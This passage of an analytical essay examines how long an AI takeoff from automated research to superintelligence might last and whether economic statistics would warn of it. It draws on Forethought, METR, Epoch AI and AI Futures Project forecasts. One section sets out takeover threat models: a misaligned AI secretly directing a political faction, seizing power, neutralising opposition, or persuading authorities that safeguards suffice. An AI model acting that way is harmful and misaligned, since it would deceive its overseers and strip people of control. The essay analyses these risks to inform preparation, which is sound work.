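AI could also learn more efficiently than people do. A human brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years. If the rules for training language models applied to brains, training a far smaller system on more data could match their performance with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. Better teaching material and freedom from biological constraints might bring further gains. Multiplying all of Forethought's guesses gives a gain of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude over the brain,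 but Forethought lowers the top of that range to 10 in case some of the gains overlap.

The total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude far exceeds any gain on record. The largest that Forethought cites is two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model equivalent to GPT-2.

### How much progress fits into a year

Forethought ran the simulation many times with parameter values drawn at random from these ranges. It rounds the results to one significant figure:

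| Total AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | 60% | 40% |
| At least ten years | 20% | 10% |

Fitting ten years of progress into one year requires r to stay high as efficiency improves by many orders of magnitude, so the efficiency ceiling must be more than about ten orders of magnitude away. Fitting in thirty years would take about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, which Forethought considers out of reach unless AI finds a fundamentally different way to make progress.

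The sudden jump at time zero is unrealistic, because AI that can do part of the research will speed it up earlier. Forethought therefore ran a version in which the boost starts at 10% and builds up over five years. It also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away, since the simulation now starts before the easy improvements are gone. The chance of three years of progress within one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%. In this version, the fast year may begin before full automation, so some of it may not count towards T.

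### Why three years of progress is not a takeoff length

Forethought's results give the time needed for a certain amount of progress, so calculating T from them also requires an assumption about how much progress separates full automation from decisive capability.

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress at that rate means a thousandfold increase. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to get from there to OpenAI's o3. A comparable step from AI that already matches human researchers would be very large, but nobody has measured how much effective compute superintelligence would require.

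Forethought uses a rough guess by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that six years of progress might let a developer run a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Each would also surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one. AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as surpassing the best expert by twice a similar gap. If ability rises steadily with effective compute, AI would reach that level after about four years of progress.

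At a constant speed-up of 8, four years of progress takes 12 months, against nine for three years and 18 for six. The general formula, for r equal to 1 and no ceiling, is:

T in months = 24 × (years of total progress needed) / speed-up

However, the guess about ability concerns AI research, while superintelligence covers virtually all cognitive tasks. AI might surpass every human researcher and still lack the data to become good at diplomacy or running a factory, which would lengthen the time to superintelligence. If the decisive capability is something narrower, such as hacking, T could be well under nine months even at the same pace of research.

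### Would a shortage of compute stop the loop?

In Forethought's formula, a given percentage increase in labour always raises research input by the same proportion, however little compute each researcher has. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They think research needs both ideas and data from experiments. A developer with millions of AI researchers and no additional chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test.

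The dispute is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought sets it at 1. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, but they cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They argue that with a value that low, a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

With an elasticity below 1, fixed compute limits research input in the same way that unautomated tasks limit output in Davidson's formula. If labour and compute have equal weight, and both equal 1 before automation, an elasticity of 0.7 gives:

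I = (0.5 × N^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.43

Unlimited labour could then raise research input only about fivefold. The 900-fold increase at time zero would already raise it about 4.5-fold, so better software could add almost nothing afterwards. With Forethought's median values for λ and φ, r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.1. With an elasticity of 1, the same 900-fold increase would raise research input thirtyfold, and further labour would keep raising it.

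Historical evidence suggests that compute for experiments is a bottleneck on software progress. Erdil and Barnett note that, of the fields they looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each at about three to four times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. Developers would be unlikely to use so much compute on experiments if clever researchers could easily do without them.

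Erdil and Barnett also argue that software libraries and AI coding tools have automated much of the programming in research without causing an explosion. This is weaker evidence because it suggests that the tasks still left to humans limit research, and that limit would no longer apply once AI did all of them.

On the other side, researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a scenario by the group behind the AI Futures forecasts, thought that with a tenth of the compute they would make progress only 40% more slowly. AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and waste less compute on bugs. But 900 times as much labour on the same chips leaves each unit of labour with 1/900 of the compute, and experience with moderate shortages may be a poor guide to one that severe.

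Forethought has another reply, based on the size of the experiments that matter most. Near-full-scale tests of new training methods use about as much compute as the leading models do, and those models have grown along with the supply of chips. The number of such tests a developer can run has therefore not risen much, yet software has kept improving. This is a reason not to assume that progress needs ever more large experiments, but it does not show that a fixed number of them would support progress at eight times the usual speed.

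Cunningham and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's attempt to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute was inconclusive. They suggest the cheap alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

Training time is a related constraint, because new software often improves AI only after a developer trains a new model, which can take months. Forethought includes today's training times in its estimate of the initial speed-up, then runs a separate version in which training must get shorter as progress accelerates. In that version, each time the pace of software progress doubles, the developer uses one doubling of software efficiency to halve the length of training. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software efficiency,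 it doubles after every six instead.

Retraining barely changes the results. The chance of three years of progress within one year is 57% with it and 56% without it. Progress accelerates more slowly with retraining, but it also slows down more gradually later because developers can let training runs become longer again. Retraining therefore seems a much smaller objection than the shortage of compute for experiments, provided that developers can shorten training in this way.

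If the elasticity is close to 1, a T of several months to a year or so is plausible. If it is 0.7, progress after time zero depends mainly on how quickly developers can obtain more chips. Effective compute might then keep growing at roughly its recent rate of tenfold a year, so another three orders of magnitude would take three years. Erdil and Barnett consider a software-only explosion unlikely, but they call the evidence low-quality and do not rule out an elasticity of 1 or more.

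### How strong the loop is already

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors ask whether AI already speeds up its own development enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips. Full automation does not guarantee this, because ideas may become harder to find more quickly than AI gets better at finding them. Partial automation may be enough if the feedback is strong.

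They measure feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it:

strength = return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both recently grown about threefold a year, so the return is about 1.

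Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Data on past models imply a response of 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The remaining factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means the loop sustains itself if one more point of capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

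Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped software engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is the estimate for recent models. The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

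This result is less certain than its distance from the threshold suggests. Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range up to tenfold a year for the whole process of developing a model. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the latest eight points, the gain over those points would exceed 15% a point.

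Other evidence suggests that 9% is too high. The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate, and research does not speed up as much as the staff do when experiments take as long as before. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would come to only 2% to 4% a point. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

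The laboratories published several measures of research automation in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues collect the figures below in their paper, and all of them are self-reported.

| Developer | Measure | Self-reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Productivity gain, according to its own staff | About fourfold |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added to its products and tools per engineer per day | About eight times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
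| Anthropic | How often its AI makes better research decisions than human researchers | 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, 50% for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months, as of July 2026 |

All four have risen quickly, but none of them measures how much faster research has become. AI can produce eight times as much code without producing eight times as many useful discoveries. A 100-fold rise could also start from a tiny share, and the level can't be worked out from OpenAI's figure. In the developers' tests of research ability, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

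Publishing the level of spending would help a great deal. In one version of Cunningham's model, the response of research to capability equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3 that measures the value of better AI relative to more AI. Even at 0.3, the share would have to be about half to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low, which is another reason to suspect that the loop is weaker than 9% a point implies. But the multiplier comes from data several years old, and the share is evidently growing fast.

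The pace of AI progress is an unreliable guide to the strength of the feedback loop. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback can become strong enough to amplify itself before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid for other reasons, such as already high research productivity. For an early sign, a developer would have to track how much each generation of AI contributes to the next.

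Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stop early. AI may be much better at improving some parts of training than others, and the parts it improves least then become the bottleneck. If two necessary steps each use half of the compute and AI reduces one of them to almost no compute, overall efficiency only doubles. Such a burst could begin at or before full automation and end long before superintelligence, so the loop's strength on one date is not enough to calculate T.

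The acceleration might also be limited to a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, because AI improves most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI research could then speed up greatly, and even be fully automated, with little or no economic effect beforehand, because the abilities that most firms need would still be improving at their usual rate.

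Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite order. They argue that by the time AI can do everything a researcher does, it will have automated a large share of ordinary jobs, and the disruption will be obvious. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require abstract reasoning alone. Many of the others involve handling samples or using laboratory equipment, which AI researchers rarely do. Their argument is therefore stronger for science in general than for the research that determines T.

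## Takeoff length from forecasts of successive milestones

Forecasters can also estimate the length of a takeoff by listing the milestones along the way and forecasting how long it will take to get from each to the next. Forethought's approach requires them to guess how many years of ordinary progress superintelligence represents. Here superintelligence is one of the milestones, so they have to guess how hard each gap is instead. AI Futures Project has used this method first in a simple model for its scenario AI 2027 and then in the more detailed AI Futures Model.

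### The AI 2027 method

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated how long human researchers would need to cross each gap without help from AI and without more computing power for training. They then divided by how much faster AI would make the research:

time to cross a gap = human-only time / AI speed-up

They assumed that the first milestone, a superhuman coder, would arrive in March 2027. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder because the AI must also be far faster than human programmers and cheap enough to run in large numbers.

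| Milestone | AI speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone (median and 80% range) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

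Nineteen years of human research would take nine months at a constant 25-fold speed-up, or four weeks at 250-fold. In the simulation, the speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold as the research proceeds, and the median dates of the two milestones are four months apart.

The superhuman coder makes programming about a hundred times faster but research only five times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people have to decide which ones are worth running. The four-year estimate for the first gap combines several possibilities. The missing skills might only need new training exercises, which human engineers could build in one to four years. Closing the gap might take people two to 15 years if the exercises also needed much more computing power, or if a scientific advance were needed.

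The median takeoff, from superhuman coder to superintelligence, lasts about a year. The 80% range runs from three months to more than 70 years, mostly because of the guesses about the later gaps. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland called the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, since it is hard to know how to ask about them. The model also leaves out growth in the supply of chips, so nothing else keeps the takeoff going if software progress slows in a simulation.

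### From coding to research taste

AI Futures Project replaced this method in December 2025 with a three-stage model. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a developer's programmers while using 5% of the developer's computing power. In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. That stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the developer's best human. The third stage is self-improvement, which leads to superintelligence and eventually to the limits of intelligence. If superintelligence is the decisive level, T is roughly the time from the start of the third stage to superintelligence.

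The same feedback loop operates in all three stages:

1. Faster coding and more chips let the developer run more experiments.
2. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so total research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by taste.
3. Research effort adds up over time and makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns.
4. More efficient software and additional chips raise effective compute, which improves both coding and taste.

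Coding becomes less important as the loop continues, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments a developer can run. Lifland recalled that in the model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about fifteenfold if research taste stayed at today's level. Doubling research taste doubles research effort without more chips, so he expects taste to drive most of a very fast takeoff.

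The length of the second stage depends partly on how good AI's research taste already is when the Automated Coder arrives. The August 2026 update from AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. AI tends to do best on such tasks, so the result may not hold for choosing the direction of a research programme. If it does, the second stage could be very short, and nearly all the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence would count towards T.

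### Could better taste sustain a takeoff by itself?

AI Futures Project calls one possible outcome a taste-only singularity. After full automation, each doubling of research speed would then take less time than the last, even with no further improvement in coding and no more chips. Whether this happens depends on two quantities:

- m, the orders of magnitude by which taste improves when software becomes ten times as efficient;
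- β, the orders of magnitude by which accumulated research effort has to grow to make software ten times as efficient.

The ratio of each doubling time to the one before is:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

This is Forethought's doubling rule with r replaced by m/β and p set to 1. Doublings get faster if b is below 1, which requires m to be greater than β.

With Lifland's median inputs, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. A tenfold gain in software efficiency then makes taste about 1.8 times as good, but requires the developer to roughly double its accumulated research effort. Taste improves more slowly than the required effort grows, so b is 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. In the AI 2027 model, b was about 0.7. If the first doubling took three months, five doublings would take 22 months with a b of 1.2 and eight months with a b of 0.7.

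The simulations vary widely around the median. Doublings get faster in 38% of them, and 17% are at least as aggressive as the AI 2027 model. The spread is wide because nobody has measured m directly. Lifland's estimate combines surveys about how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's with data on how quickly AI has moved through the human range at other skills. He told AXRP that, as far as he knew, hardly anyone had publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves. The estimate of β is somewhat better supported, since the model obtains it by reproducing AI progress since the 2010s.

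In the new model, a takeoff can still be fast when b is above 1, because developers keep adding chips and better coding still helps a little, so research speeds up more than it would from taste alone. For the same reason, extremely long takeoffs are less likely in the new model than in the old one.

### How long the takeoff lasts

In December 2025, AI Futures Project published the model's results with Lifland's inputs alongside the probabilities that he himself would give.

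| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Under three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland's own probabilities are higher mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and manufactures chips or automates the wider economy. These changes take longer than software research, but he thinks a year might be enough for them to matter. He also expects developers with a huge supply of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. Unknown mistakes in the model would probably make the real takeoff slower on balance, but he gives them less weight than the reasons to expect a faster one.

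T leaves out the second stage, so on Lifland's judgement there is at least a 30% chance that T is under one year and at least a 60% chance that it is under three years. The model's own results range from a T of a few months to cases where self-improvement stalls and superintelligence is delayed until more chips are available.

On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years from Automated Coder to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of about ten years. His median dates for the two milestones, 2032 and 2036, were four years apart. The gap between median dates can be much longer than the median takeoff because the start date and the takeoff length both have long tails, toward late dates and slow takeoffs.

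An invented example shows how large the discrepancy can be. Suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive at the start of 2028, 2030 or 2036, and the takeoff is equally likely to last six months, one year or ten years, whatever the start date. The median takeoff lasts one year, but the median date for superintelligence is mid-2036, six and a half years after the median date for the Automated Coder. A value for T should therefore come from a forecast of the length itself. Subtracting dates in the AI 2027 table gives nine months from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, which is only a rough guide for the same reason.

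Early takeoffs also tend to be fast in the model. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more sharply than in the AI 2027 model, compared with 17% of all simulations. If this is right, futures with the least time to prepare before full automation also tend to have the least time afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is not sure. He thinks a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so many chips would have accumulated by then.

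Kokotajlo also trusts the model less for takeoff speed than for the date of the Automated Coder. At this stage, he considers disputes over how to model a takeoff more important than better evidence about the inputs.

### The August 2026 revision

Until August 2026, software improvements took effect in AI Futures Project's model as soon as researchers found them. The model now includes the time needed for retraining, which makes takeoffs somewhat slower and very fast ones less likely. Forethought found that retraining made little difference, but it assumed that developers would shorten their training runs as progress accelerated. Retraining probably matters most for takeoffs of a few months, because a single long training run could take up much of that time.

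Lifland revised some inputs in the opposite direction. He raised his estimate of the best researchers' advantage in taste over the median from 3.7 times to 4 times, and his estimate of AI's rate of improvement in taste by about a tenth. If nothing else had changed since December, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. Another small revision could then produce a taste-only singularity in the median case.

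Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time in this update, adjusted both ends of the model's range. In a quarter of the simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This allowed for sequential research steps that the model might be leaving out, as it had left out retraining until then. According to a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, limits on how much research can run in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

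Halstead's minimum does not guarantee that T is at least six months, because most of the six months could pass before time zero, while AI is still acquiring research taste. But the interval also ends before superintelligence, so T would include some additional time after it.

At the slow end, he capped the same interval in each simulation at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. He expects automated chip design and production to make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. Kokotajlo and Lifland still expect faster takeoffs than the model produces.

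The August revision also introduced the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the forecasters had not agreed on this assumption, and the project's supporting documents implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns. The old and new forecasts may therefore differ partly because the forecasters were answering slightly different questions. Lifland's two-year median predates the revision.

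### METR's criticism

The model originally estimated the Automated Coder's arrival date from METR's time horizon, the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa objects that the result depends far too much on one input, which controls whether the time horizon becomes easier to double as it gets longer. Changing this input could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

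Forecasts could depend heavily on how much successive doublings of the time horizon speed up. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 5% less, it does so after 80 months, and if they all take equally long, it never does. But the first three doublings take 10.8, 11.4 and 12 months in the three cases, so a year of data would barely distinguish them.

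Kwa's alternative model has eight inputs instead of 33 and does not use the time horizon. As in Davidson's model, AI automates a growing share of research tasks and people concentrate on the rest. When AI has automated 99% of tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. The median simulation reaches that point in 2032, and most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa put the model together in about 15 hours, mostly from educated guesses, so it is mainly useful for checking whether the more complicated model's conclusions depend on its complexity.

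The criticism applies mainly to arrival dates. Kwa presents his model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, not of how long the takeoff lasts afterwards, because it does not treat research taste as a separate skill. In the AI Futures Model, the time horizon has no direct effect after the Automated Coder arrives, but it can still affect T indirectly by changing when the takeoff starts. Lifland expects growth in computing power to slow considerably in the 2030s, so a late takeoff would get less help from new chips, although the developer would start with more of them. The model also assumes that when coding ability improves quickly, research taste tends to as well.

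Kwa's model raises a different problem for T, because the automated share approaches 100% without ever reaching it, even though research output grows by a factor of hundreds. Decisive capability might then arrive while people still do a few research tasks, so anyone calculating a warning margin would have to measure from a point before full automation, such as 99%.

Since August, AI Futures Project has relied less on the time horizon. It also uses AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. Kokotajlo assumes that programmers are now twice as fast with AI, that the gain above their unaided speed doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the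 Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

All three methods give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, although the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They also estimate that AI progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. That comparison covers only the period before the Automated Coder, so it supports the general timing much more than the forecast of a one-year takeoff.

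### Deliberate pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, so the assumption that companies always go as fast as they can has already been wrong, at least briefly. Because these pauses came before full automation, they could postpone time zero but not lengthen T. Similar pauses during a takeoff would make T longer than forecast.

A pause before full automation can still increase the warning margin if AI has already begun to raise economic growth, because the statistics then have more time to show the increase. In the earlier notation, the pause raises L instead of T.

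A partial pause may gain less time than it lasts. A company that suspends large training runs but keeps testing ideas on a small scale will have better methods when it resumes, so it may make up some of the lost progress. Competitors can also overtake it. If the nearest rival is two months behind and continues at the same pace, a six-month pause by the leader delays decisive capability by at most two months.

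Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote AI 2027. In the ending where the leading company slows down, it has only a few months because China is close behind. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write an ending with enough time to be confident of solving the safety problems, but could not make the geopolitics realistic.

In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this course but does not predict that governments will follow it. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development.

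Only the part of such a delay that came after full automation would count towards T. Even a third of the ten years would add more than three years to T, which is longer than Lifland's median for the whole takeoff.

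## When AI begins to move output

A long takeoff gives no economic warning unless AI also changes growth early enough. Estimating the economic lead, L, means subtracting one interval from another:

L = capability lead − adoption lag

The capability lead is the time from when AI first becomes good enough to raise growth by a given amount until AI research is fully automated. The adoption lag is how long firms take to use that AI widely enough to affect output. L is the capability lead minus the adoption lag. If the lead is three years and firms take two years to adopt, L is one year. If firms take four years, L is minus one year.

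L also depends on the size of the growth shift, g, because AI's effect on growth builds over time. For example, growth might be half a point higher two years before full automation but three points higher only at full automation. L is then two years for a g of half a point and zero for a g of three points. Small shifts start earlier but are harder to detect, so a value of L is hard to interpret without its g.

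### Would weaker AI transform the economy first?

Paul Christiano has long argued that, years before anyone builds extremely powerful AI, someone will build a worse version that is easier to make and nearly as useful. He expected AI that could raise economic growth to 50% a year to arrive years before AI that could raise it to 100%.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, quotes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. World output must complete a doubling over four years, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before the first year in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling (9% a year) must come before a two-year doubling (41% a year). A takeoff that meets this test might still take only a few years.

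Most technologies start out crude, and Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception. His opponents cite human evolution as evidence that a modest improvement may sometimes have an enormous effect. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but humans are far better at making technology. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological skill, whereas developers try to make every AI model as useful as they can. His reply is strongest for skills that customers pay for, because developers have less reason to refine and sell weak versions of other skills.

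Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, doubts that output would respond before the point of no return, when AI reaches decisive capability and people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the advances and the delays might be different for each. Kokotajlo sees no reason to expect them at the same time.

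He describes several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- A single AI that secretly directs a political faction might be worth running at a million dollars a day. AI that replaces a large part of the workforce has to be cheaper than people.
- Seizing political or military power might take less time than designing, testing and mass-producing the machines needed to speed up the world economy.
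- A misaligned AI might only have to persuade the authorities that existing safeguards work and that people who want more are paranoid.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy. The ships and weapons behind the conquests did not cause the later industrial growth, whereas the same AI systems might be able to drive both conquest and growth.

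One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that growth accelerates noticeably only once AI has automated an unusually large share of tasks, say 30%, and that AI with so many skills might well be able to cause a point of no return. But he is referring to growth of about 9% a year or more. By Davidson's formula, automating just 1% of tasks in a year adds at least one percentage point to growth if the people who did them move to other work. Kokotajlo's answer is therefore a much weaker reason to doubt that a small rise in growth would come first than to doubt that Christiano's four-year doubling would.

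The dispute depends largely on how long firms take to adopt AI. Christiano's view holds only if firms put weaker AI to use before developers build something decisive. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects this because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did. Kokotajlo's view requires either slower adoption or AI that gains the skills for acquiring power before the skills for raising growth.

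Output could also pass Christiano's test too late to give warning. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is clever enough to neutralise its opposition but too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, but only after the point of no return. Christiano has recently worried that AI systems might try to bring down a government as soon as 2027, which would leave no time for a four-year doubling beforehand.

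### Why gradual progress can look sudden in GDP

Output could respond late even if AI improves smoothly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. While the AI part is tiny, it can grow very quickly with little effect on the total, so AI may be nearly transformative before GDP changes much.

A commenter, evidently Christiano, replied with a calculation that assumes AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output. The table extends his calculation, holding human output constant and counting back from the start of the first year in which total output doubles.

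| Years before the doubling year | AI output as a share of human output, if it triples each year | Growth over the next year | AI output as a share of human output, if it grows fivefold each year | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2% | 2% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 7% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% | 1.3% | 5% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 6.7% | 25% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |

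If AI output triples each year, AI growth alone almost exactly doubles total output over the four years before the doubling year, and ordinary growth in human output takes it past double. If AI output grows fivefold each year, total output rises by only a third over those four years, so the takeoff counts as fast by Christiano's definition. Even then, growth in total output can change well in advance, reaching 5% two years before the doubling year.

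The commenter thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, but he expected several things to slow that growth or spread out its effects. People and AI produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. The supply of computers also grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour, and investment cannot keep rising at its recent pace.

But if half of all AI labour goes into AI research, progress speeds up once AI matches the work of millions of people rather than billions. Millions of workers are a fraction of a percent of the world's workforce, so AI research could accelerate while the effect on GDP was still tiny. The commenter raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, mostly because of scenarios close to the boundary.

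Another participant considered the benefit from combining people and AI negligible, and said that a slow takeoff would be likely if this was wrong. The argument that GDP will jump suddenly therefore holds only if AI output grows faster than about threefold a year and AI is much more useful for replacing people than for helping them.

### What shortens the lead or reverses it

If a developer uses its best AI only internally, hardly any of the benefit enters GDP. National accounts generally value a firm's in-house research at cost. If the same chips and staff produce ten times as many discoveries, measured output stays the same until those discoveries lead to products that customers buy.

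A developer might also take chips away from customers. Suppose it has been using half of its computing power to serve them and cuts that share to a tenth because research has become more valuable. Customers then get a fifth of the service they had before. If better software triples what each chip can do every year, service would take about a year and a half to return to its earlier level, and the cut would shorten L by the same amount. Such a cut would be costly for developers that depend on sales to pay for new chips, but investors might cover the difference if the research looked very promising.

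Slow adoption matters more as AI improves faster. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, profitable AI systems exist for years before they spread widely enough to affect world output. By then AI has improved so much that growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year, with no period of 30% growth in between. Even an ordinary adoption lag can cause this if it is longer than the time between useful AI and superintelligence.

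Tasks that AI cannot do also hold back output, as in Davidson's model. Their effect on L is less obvious because they can slow AI research too. If checking results slows both software firms and AI laboratories, growth and full automation both come later, and L may not change much. L falls when the wider economy has more of these tasks than AI research does, for instance because nurses and builders need to handle physical things and AI researchers mostly do not.

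The last mechanism concerns measurement. To get much out of a new technology, firms have to reorganise work, train staff and put their records in order. National accounts count little of this as investment, even though it takes time that people could have spent producing something to sell. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or fall at first, then rise quickly when the changes pay off. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. The steam engine, the electric motor and the computer all needed costly reorganisation.

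A rough formula gives the size of the effect:

measured growth shift = true growth shift − annual rise in uncounted investment (as a share of output)

The J-curve delays the warning even when AI is already making the economy more productive. If AI adds one percentage point to true growth while uncounted investment rises by 1% of output each year, the statistics do not change. If this lasts two years before the investment levels off, L is two years shorter. When the investment later falls, measured growth overstates true growth for a while.

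### What lengthens the lead

L is longer if AI research is harder to automate than ordinary office work. AI might handle bookkeeping and customer support well for years while still lacking the research taste to choose good experiments. Erdil and Barnett expect such broad automation to come before full automation of research.

Commercial pressure works in the same direction. A developer that needs money for its next training run has to sell what it already has, and one that holds a model back risks losing sales to competitors. AI software also spreads more easily than electric motors did, because customers can use it on computers they already own. If AI agents can take over whole jobs without much reorganisation, adoption might take months, and uncounted investment might be small.

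### Spending on data centres

AI can raise GDP before it automates anything, because new data centres count as investment as soon as companies build them. The contribution of this spending to GDP growth is the change in spending, minus the part spent on imports.

In a hypothetical economy with a GDP of $30 trillion, spending on data centres rises from $400 billion to $700 billion in a year. The extra $300 billion is 1% of GDP. If companies spend 60% of it on imported chips and equipment, the boom adds 0.4 percentage points to growth that year. If spending then stays at $700 billion, it adds nothing to growth the next year. If spending falls back to $400 billion with the same share of imports, the drop subtracts about 0.4 points from growth.

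The increase shows that investors expect AI to be valuable, but they might be wrong. Someone watching only GDP could mistake a building boom for automation, or the end of the boom for a slowdown in AI. Total factor productivity helps distinguish the building boom from automation, since additional capital does not raise it directly.

Investment is a more useful sign if progress after full automation depends on additional chips. Chip factories are slow to build, so a takeoff that needed many more of them would show up in construction and equipment spending long before it ended. In a software-only takeoff, a developer could go from full automation to superintelligence on chips it already had, without any change in investment.

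This creates an unfortunate link between T and L. If compute for experiments is a severe bottleneck, the takeoff is long and probably visible in investment, but if better software can make up for a shortage of chips, the takeoff is short and may not show up in investment. Choosing T and L independently would therefore overstate the probability of combinations such as a short takeoff with an early economic signal.

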